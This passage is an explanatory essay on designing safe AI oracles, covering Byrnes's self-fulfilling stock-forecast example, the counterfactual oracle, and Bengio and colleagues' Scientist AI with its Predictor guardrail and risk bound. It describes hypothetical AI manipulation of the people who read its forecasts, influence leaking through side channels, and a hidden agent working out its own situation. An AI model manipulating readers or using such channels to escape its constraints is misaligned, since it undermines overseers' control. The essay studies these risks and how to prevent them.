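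He also said that his biggest mistake was using the term "self-awareness" at all. He cared about whether any step in a program happens because of its expected effects outside the program. To tell which effects are outside, he imagined running the program in encrypted form in a sealed bunker at the bottom of the ocean. Anything that would still happen there, for the same reasons, counts as inside the program. A predictor could receive a record of its own internal values and learn to predict them, which is a kind of self-knowledge, without trying to influence anything outside the program.

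Byrnes's stock market example shows that ignorance can even do harm. Suppose people secretly read a predictor's forecasts of share prices. When it forecasts a rise, they buy, which pushes the price up. When it forecasts a fall, they do nothing. Its forecasts of rises therefore come true more often than its forecasts of falls, so training gradually makes it stop forecasting falls. The predictor drifts towards self-fulfilling forecasts without any intention to manipulate.

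One of his remedies is to tell the predictor what people did with its forecasts, so that it can learn that the price rose because people acted on a forecast. A self-blind system could learn this about "the predictor in the news", but it couldn't apply the lesson to its own forecasts unless it recognized that it was that predictor. Its operators would have to use another of his remedies, such as never acting on the forecasts in a way that could affect its later data.

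### The counterfactual oracle

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke designed an oracle that may know everything about itself but gains nothing by manipulating its readers. Each time it answers a question, a random device may erase the answer before anyone reads it. The oracle receives a score only when its answer is erased, based on how well that answer matches what later happens.

Suppose the operators ask whether A or B will win a close election. If nobody reads the forecast, A has a 55% chance of winning. If the oracle publicly predicts A, A's chance rises to 60%. If it publicly predicts B, many of A's supporters give up, and B wins 90% of the time. An oracle that scores points for every correct forecast does best by predicting B, which makes B the likely winner. The counterfactual oracle scores points only for correct forecasts that nobody reads, so it does best by predicting A.

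This works only if an erased answer has no effect. Byrnes raises the possibility of a *side channel*, an unintended route by which the answer could still influence the world, such as a backup that somebody reads later. The oracle must also optimise only for its score on the current question. As Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025, an oracle that maximised its long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable. It could do that through the answers people read, even though those answers earn no points.

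An inconclusive test of self-knowledge therefore doesn't undermine the safety argument for the counterfactual oracle, which doesn't assume that the oracle lacks such knowledge. Its developers instead need evidence that the erasing device doesn't leak and that the oracle's only goal is to maximize its current score. They can inspect the device for leaks in the usual way, and a leak that lets through one answer in a million does less harm than one that lets through half. The oracle's goal is much harder to establish, and failed elicitation is weak evidence for that too.

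The design also limits what people can ask. If the device erases one answer in 100, 1,000 questions yield only ten scores to learn from, and nobody can use those ten answers. The score for a ten-year forecast takes ten years to arrive. The forecasts also describe what happens if nobody reads them, so the operators can't learn directly from them whether following the oracle's advice would work.

Bengio and colleagues avoid some of this by putting the condition in the question. The operators ask for the probability of an event assuming that the AI's answer has no influence, for instance because somebody deletes it immediately. Nobody has to actually delete any answers, but the assumption must be possible given what the system has learned. If it contradicts the training data, the conditional probability is undefined, and the system could give any number without being wrong.

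### What Scientist AI requires the system not to know

In the same 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose *Scientist AI*, a system that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals in it. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another uses them to estimate the probability of an answer. They describe it as having "no built-in situational awareness" and no persistent goals.

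Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system is dangerous as an agent only if it combines intelligence, goals and the means to affect the world. They aim to remove the goals and restrict the means to giving probabilities, so their safety argument doesn't depend mainly on ignorance, even though the design sounds self-blind. The system also keeps no memory from one question to the next, so it can't build up a picture of its situation over time.

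They recognise that a hidden agent could still work out its situation from the wording of a question. They therefore recommend leaving the AI out of the question or, if that isn't possible, stipulating that it has no connection to the world. They try not to supply self-knowledge, but they also plan for the possibility that the system acquires it.

In the 2026 version, Bengio and colleagues explicitly let the system know that its answers have effects. Its central component, the *Predictor*, is meant to forecast the consequences of its own published answers. It needs this ability because it also serves as a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates how much the release would raise the risk of harm, and the system withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

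Developers may not reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers, a restriction that Bengio and colleagues call *consequence-invariant* training. Training may use only a fixed set of data. If a forecast about an election changes the result, developers can record this in the data for a later training run, but they can't use it to reward or penalise the current Predictor. Nobody may choose between versions of the Predictor according to what happened after people used them, so a company couldn't keep whichever version its customers like best. This also rules out the kind of selection that Byrnes's commenter worried about, in which prediction projects survive because of what their answers cause.

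They then prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with about the same training error, before training favours any of them. *C* is the greatest factor by which training could increase that share. For example, if *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If the developers have underestimated *C* a thousandfold, the chance is still at most one in 1,000.

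Such a bound could provide the margin that a self-blind oracle lacks, but only if someone can justify the numbers. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that *C* is small because nothing in training rewards harm, but they don't measure either value. Commenters on Byrnes's posts would probably dispute the argument about *C*, since a dangerous model might be favoured for being simple. Bengio and colleagues also concede that the Predictor could have internal beliefs that it can't express in words, but argue that it would still need to make coordinated errors to use them for harm.

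Scientist AI doesn't rely on a claim about what the system knows about itself, so the design survives if such a claim fails. Whether it meets the pragmatic standard depends on evidence about how developers train it. They can keep records that show whether feedback from the world entered the training, which is easier to audit than what a superhuman system knows. But the 2026 design is still incomplete, because Bengio and colleagues state what the program that prepares the data must do but don't provide a finished algorithm. The full design also requires training from scratch, because an existing language model may have learned human drives from human text.

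The largest drawback is that the guarantee covers a Predictor, while many customers want an agent. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues noted that somebody could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next, carrying out the answers and feeding the results back in. This could also give the combined system the situational awareness that the original design was meant to leave out. The 2026 guarantee does not extend to agents built on top of the Predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls. For example, if an agent proposed installing a software patch, the Predictor would estimate the likely consequences, but other safeguards would remain in place in case its estimate was wrong.
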